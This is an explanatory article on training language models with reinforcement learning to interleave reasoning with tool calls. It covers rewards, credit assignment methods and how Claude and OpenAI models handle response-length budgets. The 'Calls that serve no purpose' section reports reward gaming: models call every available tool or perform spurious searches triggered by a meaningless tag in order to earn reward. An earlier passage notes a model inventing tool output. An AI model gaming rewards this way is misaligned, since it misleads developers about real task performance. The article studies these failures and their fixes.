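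Their remedy starts with the choice of teacher for the warm-up. They compared two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME but used Python differently. GPT-OSS wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that built on variables from earlier calls. MiniMax's snippets averaged 325 tokens and were usually self-contained programs. GPT-OSS used the tool on 99.7% of problems, and MiniMax on 66.4%. A 4B student trained on GPT-OSS's examples made 29.3 calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per response. A student trained on MiniMax's examples made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. Short snippets are probably easier for a small model to write correctly, and they let the model react to each result before continuing.

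Three choices about the examples also made a difference:

- The researchers kept problems that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without it. On HMMT 2025, another student competition, the 4B student scored 75.0% after training on these problems and 69.6% after training on random ones.
- They mixed in examples without tools. A student that had seen only tool use did badly when it had no tool, falling from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME, in part because it kept writing code and making up the output. With the mixture it recovered to 49.0%.
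- They dropped examples longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised the HMMT score from 78.3% to 82.5%.

The length of the warm-up mattered just as much. Early on, the 30B student copied the form of tool use, calling Python constantly to little effect, and its accuracy fell. The calls later became useful, but with still more training the student began to copy incidental features of the teacher, such as response length. Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the student after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Training collapsed for the 1-pass and 16-pass students, even though the 16-pass student started with a higher score than the 8-pass one. A good test score is therefore not enough to show that a model is ready for reinforcement learning.

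They used GSPO for the reinforcement learning, a relative of GRPO that compares the old and new models over whole responses instead of single tokens. They did not reward the model for calling Python. Instead, they gathered 4,325 olympiad-style problems that a strong DeepSeek model got wrong in at least three of eight attempts, expecting a model to use the tool when words alone were not enough. Each problem appeared both with and without the tool, and a rollout could include up to 128 tool calls.

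| BeyondAIME accuracy (%) | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no tool | 54.3 | 66.0 |
| Before training, with Python | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| After training, no tool | 58.5 | 71.0 |
| After training, with Python | 71.3 | 82.5 |

On this test, the trained models also did better than the originals when neither used Python. About 5 points of the 30B model's 16.5-point gain over its original score without a tool therefore don't depend on Python, which leaves about 11 that do. On the 2025 AIME, the 4B model scored 82.5% without Python before training. After training, it scored 96.7% with Python and 79.2% without it. The habit of using Python also carried over from maths to other subjects. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 30B model rose from 61.5% without the tool to 73.2% with it.

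### Rewarding each action

An outcome reward doesn't measure the quality of individual tool calls. *DeepTool* replaces it with a reward for each action, based on how closely the action resembles an expert's.

DeepSeek-V3.2 generates the expert examples in two roles. A "manager" is given a correct solution and decides what the next step should achieve, and an "actor" writes the thinking and code for that step. The pipeline also deliberately introduces errors into some steps, and the actor then has to recover. With a probability of 10% in the warm-up data and 20% in the reinforcement learning data, it either corrupts the actor's code or returns a false error, such as a timeout. In one example, the corrupted code misspells "import", Python reports a syntax error, and the next step corrects the spelling.

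After a warm-up on these examples, reinforcement learning cuts each expert response into separate steps. The model sees the question and the expert's steps so far, and writes its own thinking and action for the next one. If the format is wrong, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

reward = 2 × (length of the matching text) / (length of the model's action + length of the expert's action)

The formula doesn't include the thinking, so the model can reason in any way that leads to a similar action. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to both the thinking and the action.

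A resemblance score is a crude measure of quality. If the expert wrote "150\*50" and the model wrote "150\*5", five characters match and the reward is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the result is wrong by a factor of ten. The model would get a lower reward for writing "50\*150", which is correct.

| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy (%) | Warm-up without thinking | Warm-up with thinking | After reinforcement learning |
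|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 3.2% to 40.4% on the 2024 AIME. Most of that gain came from training on examples with thinking between the tool calls, which brought the score to 38.3% before any reinforcement learning. The action reward helped much more on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. With that reward, however, the AMC score fell by four points, and a 4B model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 35.0% to 30.0%.

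The evidence also doesn't show that an action reward beats an outcome reward. *DeepTool* compares its model with versions of ToRL and ReTool that its researchers trained on those systems' outputs, and these versions score well below the originals. SimpleTIR, which also builds on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME with an outcome reward, though it used different data and a different training budget.

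*DeepTool* trains the model with reinforcement learning episodes that are only one step long. In each episode, the model continues from the expert's history, never from its own earlier calls. It still learns to produce responses with many steps, so a model that writes long interleaved responses was not necessarily rewarded for results many steps away.

### Calls that serve no purpose

If developers reward a model directly for using tools, to keep it from ignoring them, it may call tools just to earn the reward. Dariani and colleagues report that different rewards caused failures in their chemistry models, including excessive calls and episodes that never finished. One version of the reward measured the fraction of necessary tools the model had called and deducted nothing for extra calls, so a model could score well by calling every tool in the pool.

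To discourage the model from calling every tool, another version uses the F1 score, which combines the fraction of necessary tools that the model called with the fraction of its calls that were necessary. If a question needs three tools and the model calls those three and 15 others, the first fraction is 1 but the second is 3/18, so the F1 score is only 0.29.

A bonus can also increase tool use without improving accuracy much. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested one on agents that use tools to examine images. The bonus, given for correct answers that involved a successful tool call, quickly drove tool use towards 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally. A model trained without the bonus rarely used tools by the end, yet training without tools from the start produced a worse model, so the tools had apparently helped with learning.

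An outcome reward gives no credit for tool calls themselves, but it doesn't discourage useless ones either. If a model runs an unnecessary search, ignores the result and answers correctly, it gets the full reward, and training reinforces the search along with the rest of the response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, showed how this can teach a model to call tools for the wrong reason. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number in front of every factual question. They tested the model on maths problems with and without the tag.

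On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model searched the web for 0.9% of problems without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a developer who looked only at the answers would probably have missed the extra searches. The searches can also lower accuracy, which dropped from 93.4% to 81.6% with another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer.

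Tags that suggested Python had almost no such effect on the maths problems. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at those problems, while its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. On this view, a model picks up a false cue for a tool only once it has learned that the tool helps. The wording of the cue also mattered, since Python tags on factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

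To fix this, they had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. This practically eliminated the effect without reducing accuracy. The penalty is steep, since two unnecessary calls cancel out a correct answer, and it depends on the judge's accuracy. Unnecessary calls are easy to identify in a test with only factual questions and maths problems, but a judge would find it much harder to tell whether a coding agent needed to read a certain file.

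### When tool output derails the model

Training with many tool calls often becomes unstable. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the unfamiliar text that tools return. The mask keeps the model from learning to produce this text, but the model still has to continue from it. After an odd error message or a dump of numbers, its predictions are less certain and it is more likely to pick an improbable token. That token becomes part of the context for the next one, and the problem gets worse over successive calls. In one rollout from the paper, the model's first stretch of text was normal, the second and third contained some improbable passages, and the fourth ended in nonsense.

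Improbable tokens are dangerous because they cause large updates. Leaving aside the weights that the objective gives each token, the size of the update at a token c is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the model's probability for the token it wrote and j runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The square root is about 0.014 if the model writes the likely one and 1.4 if it writes the unlikely one, a hundred times larger. The ratio ρ makes matters worse. In a failed rollout, where the advantage is negative, the clip puts no upper limit on it. If the old probability was tiny, a small change in the model can multiply it many times over.

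A second problem is that when a rollout ends in nonsense, the bad reward also counts against the sensible steps at the beginning. The model may learn to avoid making several calls and go back to making only one.

Xue and colleagues look for what they call void turns, stretches of model output that contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. These are rare in successful rollouts and common in failing ones. If a rollout has a void turn, they set the mask to 0 for the entire rollout, which removes it from the update. Two more obvious filters, one for improbable tokens and one for large values of ρ, did not stop the instability.

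Their 7B model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 22.1% for reinforcement learning without tools. Training with several tool calls but no filter gave worse results than training without tools. As with Qwen3, giving the untrained model Python lowered its accuracy, from 51.9% to 18.0% on MATH500.

Cheng and colleagues dealt with the same instability by making one update from each batch of rollouts instead of four. The model being updated was therefore always the one that had written the rollouts. For the 30B model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, they also recorded which parts it had used while writing and reused that choice in training. Xue and colleagues avoid the warm-up because it may narrow what the model discovers, while Cheng and colleagues consider it essential. However, the two groups started from very different models, since Xue and colleagues used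 a plain base model and Cheng and colleagues used a finished reasoning model.

### Waiting for tools

Tool calls also slow training down. While a program runs, the processors that generate text may have nothing to do. Li and colleagues measured the average time for a training step on eight graphics processors:

| Maximum calls per response | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 118 |
| 1 | 237 |
| 2 | 288 |

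For practical reasons, most of ToRL's experiments allowed only one Python call per response, although allowing a second raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about two percentage points. After the limit, the software ignored any further code and the model had to finish in words. Some of ToRL's results therefore reflect this limit rather than how much a model would use Python if it could call it freely.

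Running code safely also takes longer. The fastest method Li and colleagues tried was not isolated from the training system, so they chose a slower sandbox because a crash in the model's program could have brought down the whole run. Feng and colleagues reduced the waiting by using a pool of sandboxes that picked up jobs whenever they were free, so one slow program did not hold up the others. They also saved the model's internal calculations at each call, so it only had to process the new output when it resumed.

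Another drawback of tools that connect to live services is that their answers change over time. Dariani and colleagues had to drop 57 of their 1,623 training questions because the chemistry tools no longer returned the values in the reference solutions. Search-R1 avoided this problem by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, but its searches during training could not return newer information.

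## Dividing credit between thinking and tool calls

The basic masked objective gives a wasted search the same credit as the search that found the answer. Dividing credit more finely requires first defining what counts as one decision.

### Two descriptions of one rollout

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent takes an action, a transition rule produces the next state, and the agent may receive a reward. A reward that arrives k actions later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

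A response with tool calls fits this description in two ways.

| | Every token is an action | Every step is an action |
|---|---|---|
| State | The context before the token | The context at the start of the step |
| Action | One token | A stretch of thinking plus the tool call or answer that ends it |
| Transition | The token joins the context; after the last token of a call, so does the tool result | The whole step and its tool result join the context |
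| Discount | Once per generated token | Once per step |

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe both versions in *Turn-PPO*, but they call a step a "turn". For a response without tools, *Hista and Numca* (2026) gives the standard token version, in which transitions are deterministic, the discount is 1 and the reward comes only at the end.

A thinking token changes the state predictably, because the next state is the old context with that token added. A tool result comes from outside. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the probability of a whole rollout τ as

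p(τ) = p(o₀) · Πₜ Πᵢ π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ,ᵢ) · Πₜ P_env(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here o₀ is the question, aₜ,ᵢ is token i of step t, hₜ,ᵢ is everything before that token, and oₜ₊₁ is the tool result that follows the complete step aₜ. The π factors are the model's probabilities, which anyone with the model can compute. The P_env factors are the environment's probabilities, which can be sampled only by running the tool. Training doesn't require computing P_env, because it does not depend on the model's parameters and so drops out of the gradient of log p(τ). In code, the mask excludes the tool-result tokens from the loss for the same reason.

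A tool result can come from outside the model without being random. A working calculator always returns 7500 for 150 × 50, and a good model would expect it to. But the model's probabilities don't determine what the calculator returns. If the calculator had a bug, the wrong number would enter the context even if the model expected the right one.

### A long thought and a long interaction

Suppose two responses contain the same amount of generated text. Response A is one uninterrupted stretch of thinking. Response B contains 40 tool calls, each with 600 tokens of thinking, a 150-token request and a 1,000-token result. The table excludes the final answers.

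| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Request tokens | 0 | 6,000 |
| Tool result tokens | 0 | 40,000 |
| Transcript | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Actions, if every token is one | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Actions, if every step is one | 1 | 40 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first call in B gets credit for 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, of a reward given after the last call. A is a single step, so the discount doesn't reduce its reward. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a one-step task a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice and one payoff.

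With a discount of 0.9999 per token, the first token of either response receives 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, of the reward. Under the other discount, the first token of A received all of it. If the per-token discount also applied to tokens in tool results, the first token of B would receive only about 0.0009.

Many methods avoid the issue by not discounting. Ren and colleagues prove that without discounting (γ = 1), the token and step descriptions have the same expected reward, so training maximises the same objective under either one. They also prove that the gradient for a step is the sum of the gradients for its tokens.

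If the method also uses one shared advantage, training treats A and B the same. Suppose they are both correct attempts at the same question, each with an advantage of +1. Every token in A and every generated token in B then gets a weight of 1/30,000. Nothing in the calculation reflects the 40 tool results that B received.

The model still learns different things from the two. Most of the tokens that the update reinforces in B come after tool results, so the model practices responding to those results. B's reward is also noisier, since it depends partly on what the tools happened to return. Li, Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason GRPO's estimates are less stable over many steps. In their experiments with WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, GRPO training often collapsed abruptly.

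### Thoughts as actions

In ReAct, a thought is an action that returns no observation. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalize a similar idea as a decision process and ask why a reward would lead a model to think.

A "thought MDP" adds a thought state and a set of thought actions to an ordinary Markov decision process. A thought action changes the thought state predictably, leaves the environment's state unchanged and earns no reward. An optimal agent in this process never thinks, because thinking k times before acting would multiply its expected reward by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, and it could do better by taking the same action at once.

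Thinking therefore only helps an agent that is not yet optimal. In state s, with thought state τ, their learning rule chooses a thought that leads to τ′ only if

γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every available action a

where v is the expected discounted reward from a state under the agent's current behaviour, and q is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. The thought has to improve what the agent does next by enough to cover the delay. At 0.9999 per token, 1,000 tokens of thinking multiply the value of success by about 0.905. A model with a 50% chance of success would have to raise it above about 55% for the thinking to be worthwhile. With no discount, any improvement is enough, and pressure to stop thinking has to come from somewhere else.

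The model must also have something better to switch to. Hanna and Corrado tested this by asking language models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without correct partial sums in the prompt. The partial sums raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 5% to 96%. But they left only one addition to do, so the test shows the value of good intermediate work more than the model's ability to produce it.

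In a second experiment, a small agent moved around a five-by-five grid. It could also write the labels A and B, which did not affect the grid but which it had learned to associate with walking to opposite corners. When the researchers rewarded it for visiting both corners in order, it learned to write A, walk to one corner, write B and walk to the other. An agent that could not write labels learned much more slowly, but it did make some progress. Its past moves were in its context, and two or three moves in the same direction made it likely to continue towards that corner. So an action in the environment can also work as a thought. The same is probably true of a tool call, which stays in the context and influences what the model writes next, whatever the tool returns.

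Whether a tool call is a thought or an action depends on the tool. A call to an acting tool is clearly an action. A call to a computing tool is much closer to a thought, because it changes nothing outside the model and earns no reward. A call to a lookup tool also leaves the world unchanged, but it doesn't fit well as a thought because the thought MDP assumes that the agent can already see the full state of its environment. Hanna and Corrado leave partly hidden environments to future work. In such an environment, even an optimal agent, which might never need to think, could still need to look up last month's energy consumption.

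They also use the same discount for thinking and acting, but suggest γ^(1/k) for a thought if it takes 1/k as long as an action. In B, a step contains 750 generated tokens. If the discount is 0.99 per step, the equivalent discount per token is 0.99^(1/750), or about 0.999987. The first token of A then receives about 0.67 of the reward, almost the same as the first call in B. Whether the two responses look equally long or very different therefore depends on how time is measured.

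### Comparing steps from the same state

One way to judge a step is to compare it with other steps that the model took in the same situation. Running the model again from every situation would take a lot of compute. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, an algorithm that instead uses situations that recur by chance. It runs eight rollouts of the same task and groups the steps taken from each environment state that occurs more than once.

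The return of a step is the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on:

Rₜ = Σₖ γ^(k−t) rₖ, with k running from t to the end

GiGPO subtracts the group's mean return to get a step advantage, Aˢ, and in one version also divides by the standard deviation. It adds Aˢ to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole episode, Aᴱ:

A = Aᴱ + ω Aˢ, with ω = 1 in the experiments

Take an agent in a web shop. In one rollout it clicks the wrong item on the results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it for a reward of 1. In another it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. All three clicks start from the same results page. With γ = 0.9 and no division by the standard deviation, GiGPO scores them as follows:

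| Click | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.9 | +0.357 |
| Wrong item | 0.729 | +0.186 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.543 |

GRPO would give the clicks on the right and wrong items equal credit because they belong to the same successful rollout. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but only because of the discount, since both returns would be 1 with γ = 1. Even with the discount, the wrong click gets a positive score because the agent recovered from it.

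The gains over GRPO were large. These are average success rates over three runs, for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Test and model | GRPO (%) | GiGPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 | 13.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 90.2 | 12.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 67.4 | 10.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 75.2 | 9.1 |

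GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. However, ALFWorld suits the method unusually well because it has a limited number of rooms and objects. Over 65% of the state groups contained more than one step. By contrast, two differently worded web searches will rarely return exactly the same page. If no states repeat, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) relaxes the requirement for identical states by grouping similar free-text observations.

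GiGPO also relies on the boundary between the model and its environment, because its states consist only of what the environment shows. If they included the model's earlier thinking, almost no two would match. Within a step, however, GiGPO gives the same advantage to the chain of thought and the action that follows it.

### Estimating the value of each step

PPO doesn't need repeated states, because its second neural network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from any point in a rollout. The critic usually makes an estimate at every token. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes estimation harder, since the context usually grows by one token but occasionally by a whole tool result. In their turn-PPO, the critic makes an estimate only at the start of each step, and the whole step gets one advantage. Turn-PPO did better than the token version on WebShop and Sokoban.

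Ren and colleagues measured how much a critic's estimates vary between and within steps, using 2,048 rollouts from a search agent with about eight steps each. In the median rollout, differences between steps accounted for 89.5% of the variation, and differences between tokens in the same step accounted for the rest.

Their method, multiscale policy optimization (MPO), starts with an advantage for each step and then adjusts it for individual tokens. Suppose the critic estimates a 50% chance of success throughout one step of B, and 85% once the tool result arrives. Ignoring later steps, the step's advantage is 0.35. Turn-PPO would assign 0.35 to each of the step's 750 tokens. MPO passes the jump back from the end of the step, multiplying it by 0.95 at each token, and keeps the average advantage at 0.35. The last token of the request would get about 0.69. The thinking tokens would get about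 0.34, because the jump shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the 150-token request.

Between steps, MPO uses a separate factor, λ, of 0.80 per step. This factor controls how much an advantage depends on what happened later in the rollout and how much on the critic's estimate. Unlike γ, it does not make late rewards less valuable. These settings give a nominal range of 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 steps, and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 tokens within a step.

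Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 48.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure facts, when trained with MPO, compared with 39.3% with GRPO, 40.9% with ordinary PPO and 43.8% with the best competing method. On GAIA, it scored 39.5% with MPO and 35.6% with the best competing method.

In an ablation that gave each step one advantage, with no adjustment for tokens, the BrowseComp-Plus score was 41.8%, only about one point above PPO. Adding the adjustment within steps raised the score by another 6.3 points, even though only about a tenth of the variation in the critic's estimates occurred within steps. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be chance, but the comparison suggests that assigning credit by step is not enough.

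### Branching after tool results

Another way to find out whether a moment mattered is to go back to it and continue differently. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, chose the moments by measuring entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, often above its level at the start of the response. Search results raised it more than Python output did, perhaps because a page of new information leaves more ways to continue than a calculated number does.

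The ARPO algorithm generates some complete rollouts and saves the rest of its budget for branches. After each tool result, it compares the entropy of the next few tokens with that at the start of the response. If the increase is large enough, the model writes several continuations from that point. In tests with a budget of 16 rollouts, generating eight complete ones worked best.

Tokens on separate branches get different advantages, and the tokens before the split in effect get the average. If three branches have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, the tokens they share get −1/3. The model therefore learns which response to the tool result worked, and the earlier search doesn't get all the credit or blame.

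| Test and model | GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten maths and knowledge tests, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Same tests, Llama3.1-8B | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Same tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GAIA, Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 38.8 |
| GAIA, Qwen3-14B | 36.9 | 43.7 |

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO also made about half as many tool calls as GRPO during training. Dong and colleagues attribute the reduction to ARPO's selective branching. Part of the reduction comes from branching itself, since a branch reuses the calls made before the split.

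Later methods changed where and when to branch. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) discourages repeated branching when several tool-call steps in a row have high entropy. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches at the tool call instead of after the result, and only when every attempt that used a tool has failed. The model can then try a different request when the original one may have been the problem.

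### Decisive points away from the tools

High entropy shows that the model could easily have written something else, but not that the alternative would have changed the answer. *APPO* (2026) points out that the uncertainty may only concern wording. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds the objection that tool results mark only some of the decisive points in a response.

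They support it with three maths problems. In the first, the model listed all 16 candidate numbers before calling Python, which correctly picked out the ten primes. In the second, the model had to consider every way of placing brackets in an expression but listed only six before calling Python. Python evaluated those six correctly and returned two values, when the right answer was four. In the third, Python raised the same error twice, but the model answered correctly from algebra it had done before either call.

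Their algorithm, CBPO, therefore looks for branching points throughout the response. It checks the entropy of a short window every 64 tokens and gives lower priority to rollouts and positions that already have branches. With a budget of 16, it generates six complete rollouts and up to ten branches. It then calculates a "contrastive branch value", the standard deviation of the rewards among continuations with exactly the same beginning. If two of four continuations succeed, the value is 0.5. If all four succeed or all four fail, it is 0, however uncertain the model was. CBPO scales advantages up where the value is higher than usual and down where it is lower.

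| Average score | GiGPO | ARPO | CBPO | CBPO's gain over ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five maths tests, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.1 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
| Five maths tests, Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 2.2 |
| Five search tests, Qwen3-1.7B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 1.8 |
| Five search tests, Qwen3-4B | 54.3 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 1.8 |

These gains are modest, and CBPO and ARPO differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of looking beyond tool results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test a version of CBPO that branches only at tool boundaries. The evidence for the contrastive value is also weak. Removing it lowered the maths average by about three points, but under the paper's settings the contrastive value can change an advantage by at most 10%, and most of the 1.7B model's drop in score came from four AIME problems.

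The bracket example may be compatible with the finding that a critic's estimates change mainly between steps, because a critic may not notice a mistake until its consequences appear. If the model lists six arrangements and leaves some out, the estimated chance of success might fall only when Python returns too few values. The estimate would then change at the tool boundary, although the mistake was made in the thinking. The kind of tool probably matters too. With a calculator, much depends on what the model decides to calculate, while with a search engine, more depends on what comes back. In the CBPO experiments with the 1.7B model, GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.5 points on the search tests and by only 1.0 on the maths tests. This is consistent with a difference between tools, though the search scores also had more room to improve.

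### How far training tells the two lengths apart

With an outcome reward, no discount and one shared advantage, training does not tell reasoning length from interaction length.

However, that is a property of the algorithm, and interleaved thinking does not require it. GiGPO and turn-PPO treat A as one decision and B as 40, so interaction length affects the calculation again. They still give the thinking and the call within a step the same credit. CBPO can give different credit to a good plan and a bad tool call, or to different parts of a long thought, but it does so by comparing outcomes, without treating tool-call positions specially.

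We therefore can't tell the training horizon from a transcript. If the training method discounts by step, the reward is immediate in A and up to 39 steps away in B. If it discounts by token, the reward is equally far from the start of A and B. The experiments described here used open-weight models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show which distance applies to the leading models.

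## What limits the length of a response and how it is measured

During training, the algorithm determines whether 30,000 tokens of thinking count as one decision or as thousands. Once a model is in use, developers and providers limit how long a response can be, and their limits also differ in what they count.

### Why a response stops

The model usually ends its own turn by writing a final answer instead of another tool call, but the context can easily influence this choice. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, if a developer adds a line of text after every tool result, Claude may come to expect the user to speak at that point and end its turn without writing anything.

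Claude can also stop for other reasons:

| Why Claude stops | What happens next |
|---|---|
| It calls a tool that the developer runs | The developer returns the result and the turn continues |
| It reaches the token limit for the request | The output breaks off, sometimes in the middle of a tool call |
| It reaches the loop limit for provider-run tools, 10 iterations by default | The developer sends the unfinished response back and the turn continues |
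| It fills the context window | The output breaks off |

The token limit is strict, but it applies separately to each request in a tool loop. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that it therefore doesn't limit the cost of a whole turn. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a turn of 20 requests could contain up to 320,000 generated tokens. OpenAI's similar limit covers both reasoning and visible text. A model can reach it while still reasoning, and the developer then pays for the tokens without getting an answer. OpenAI suggests that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

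Developers can cap tool calls as well as tokens. OpenAI lets them limit the number of calls to its built-in tools in one response. Harnesses may have their own limits. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can stop a loop after a set number of turns, output tokens or total tokens.

### Budgets for a whole turn

Developers using older Claude models can set a budget for thinking alone. Normally this budget has to be smaller than the request's token limit, because thinking counts towards that limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an exception for interleaved thinking, where the budget covers all the thinking in an assistant turn. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per request and a thinking budget of 40,000, Claude could think for 8,000 tokens in each of a turn's five requests. The budget is a target for reasoning length, and the number of tool calls doesn't affect it. Claude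 4.7 and later models no longer accept this budget.

Newer models have a broader alternative in beta. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a single allowance for thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final text. Claude sees a running countdown of the tokens it has left, so it can pace itself and finish properly. In Anthropic's example, Claude audits a code repository for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

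| Request | New tool results | New text from Claude | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The developer's program sends the whole history again with each request, but the budget counts each piece of text only once.

Under a task budget, reasoning and tool use draw on the same tokens. A search that returns a 10,000-token page leaves 10,000 fewer for thinking, and Claude thinks less as the budget runs down. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

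### Effort levels

For most purposes, developers now choose an effort level instead of a number of tokens. Claude's levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting affects every token Claude writes, including tool calls, and works even with thinking turned off. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer calls and combine several operations in one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort influences how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it.

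Anthropic also describes effort as tuning "depth" and task budgets as tuning "breadth". This description of effort is too narrow, because higher effort also leads the model to read more files and run more tests, which is breadth in the ordinary sense.

The amount of thinking doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tool calls. According to Anthropic, the first request after a user's message usually contains most of the reasoning, and Claude can skip thinking on later requests that only process tool results, even at the max setting. Suppose Claude thinks for 8,000 tokens before its first call and then makes 30 routine calls with almost no thinking between them. Another 30 such calls would double the interaction length but barely change the reasoning length.

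OpenAI has similar levels, and some models also offer "none" or "minimal". OpenAI describes the setting as guiding how much the model thinks and doesn't define it in terms of tool calls, but its advice on choosing a level mentions them. It recommends "none" for urgent tasks that don't benefit from reasoning or chains of tool calls, and "xhigh" for deep research and agentic tasks that need long runs. Some models also have a "pro" mode that does more work on a request, which developers set separately from effort.

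The same effort level can produce different amounts of work. For example, Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "high" produces different amounts of thinking on the two models.

### How models learn to control their length

A model can learn to follow a length setting if the prompt states a target and the reward depends on how closely the response matches it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an open example. Each training problem came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and the reward was

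r_total = r_task − α · |l_target − l_y|

where r_task is the reward for solving the problem, l_target is the requested length, l_y is the actual length, and α sets the cost of each token of difference.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and α is 0.0001. If the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 2,500 tokens gets 0.95 and a correct response of 6,000 tokens gets 0.60. If the target is 6,000, the 6,000-token response gets the full 1. The model therefore learns to adjust the length of its response to the target in the prompt. To make this easier, the researchers used a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, whereas the earlier method L1 drew targets from a continuous range.

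A word such as "low" could work the same way as a number. Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their guides what their effort levels do, but not how they train models to use them, so their models may have learned the levels differently.

Other penalties simply discourage length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several. One penalises long responses less heavily, so that the model still has room for hard problems. Another changes in size during training according to the model's accuracy. Such penalties also appear in agent training. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the developers of MiMo-V2.6, an open-weight model, penalised successful runs that were too long.

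A penalty on tokens is not the same as a penalty on tool calls. A reward could include both:

reward = r_task − α · (generated tokens) − β · (tool calls)

Suppose a calculation takes 2,000 tokens in words, or 150 tokens of code and one call to Python. With α at 0.0001, the cost of each option depends on β:

| Penalty per call (β) | Cost in words | Cost with Python | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
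| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 | Python |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.315 | Words |

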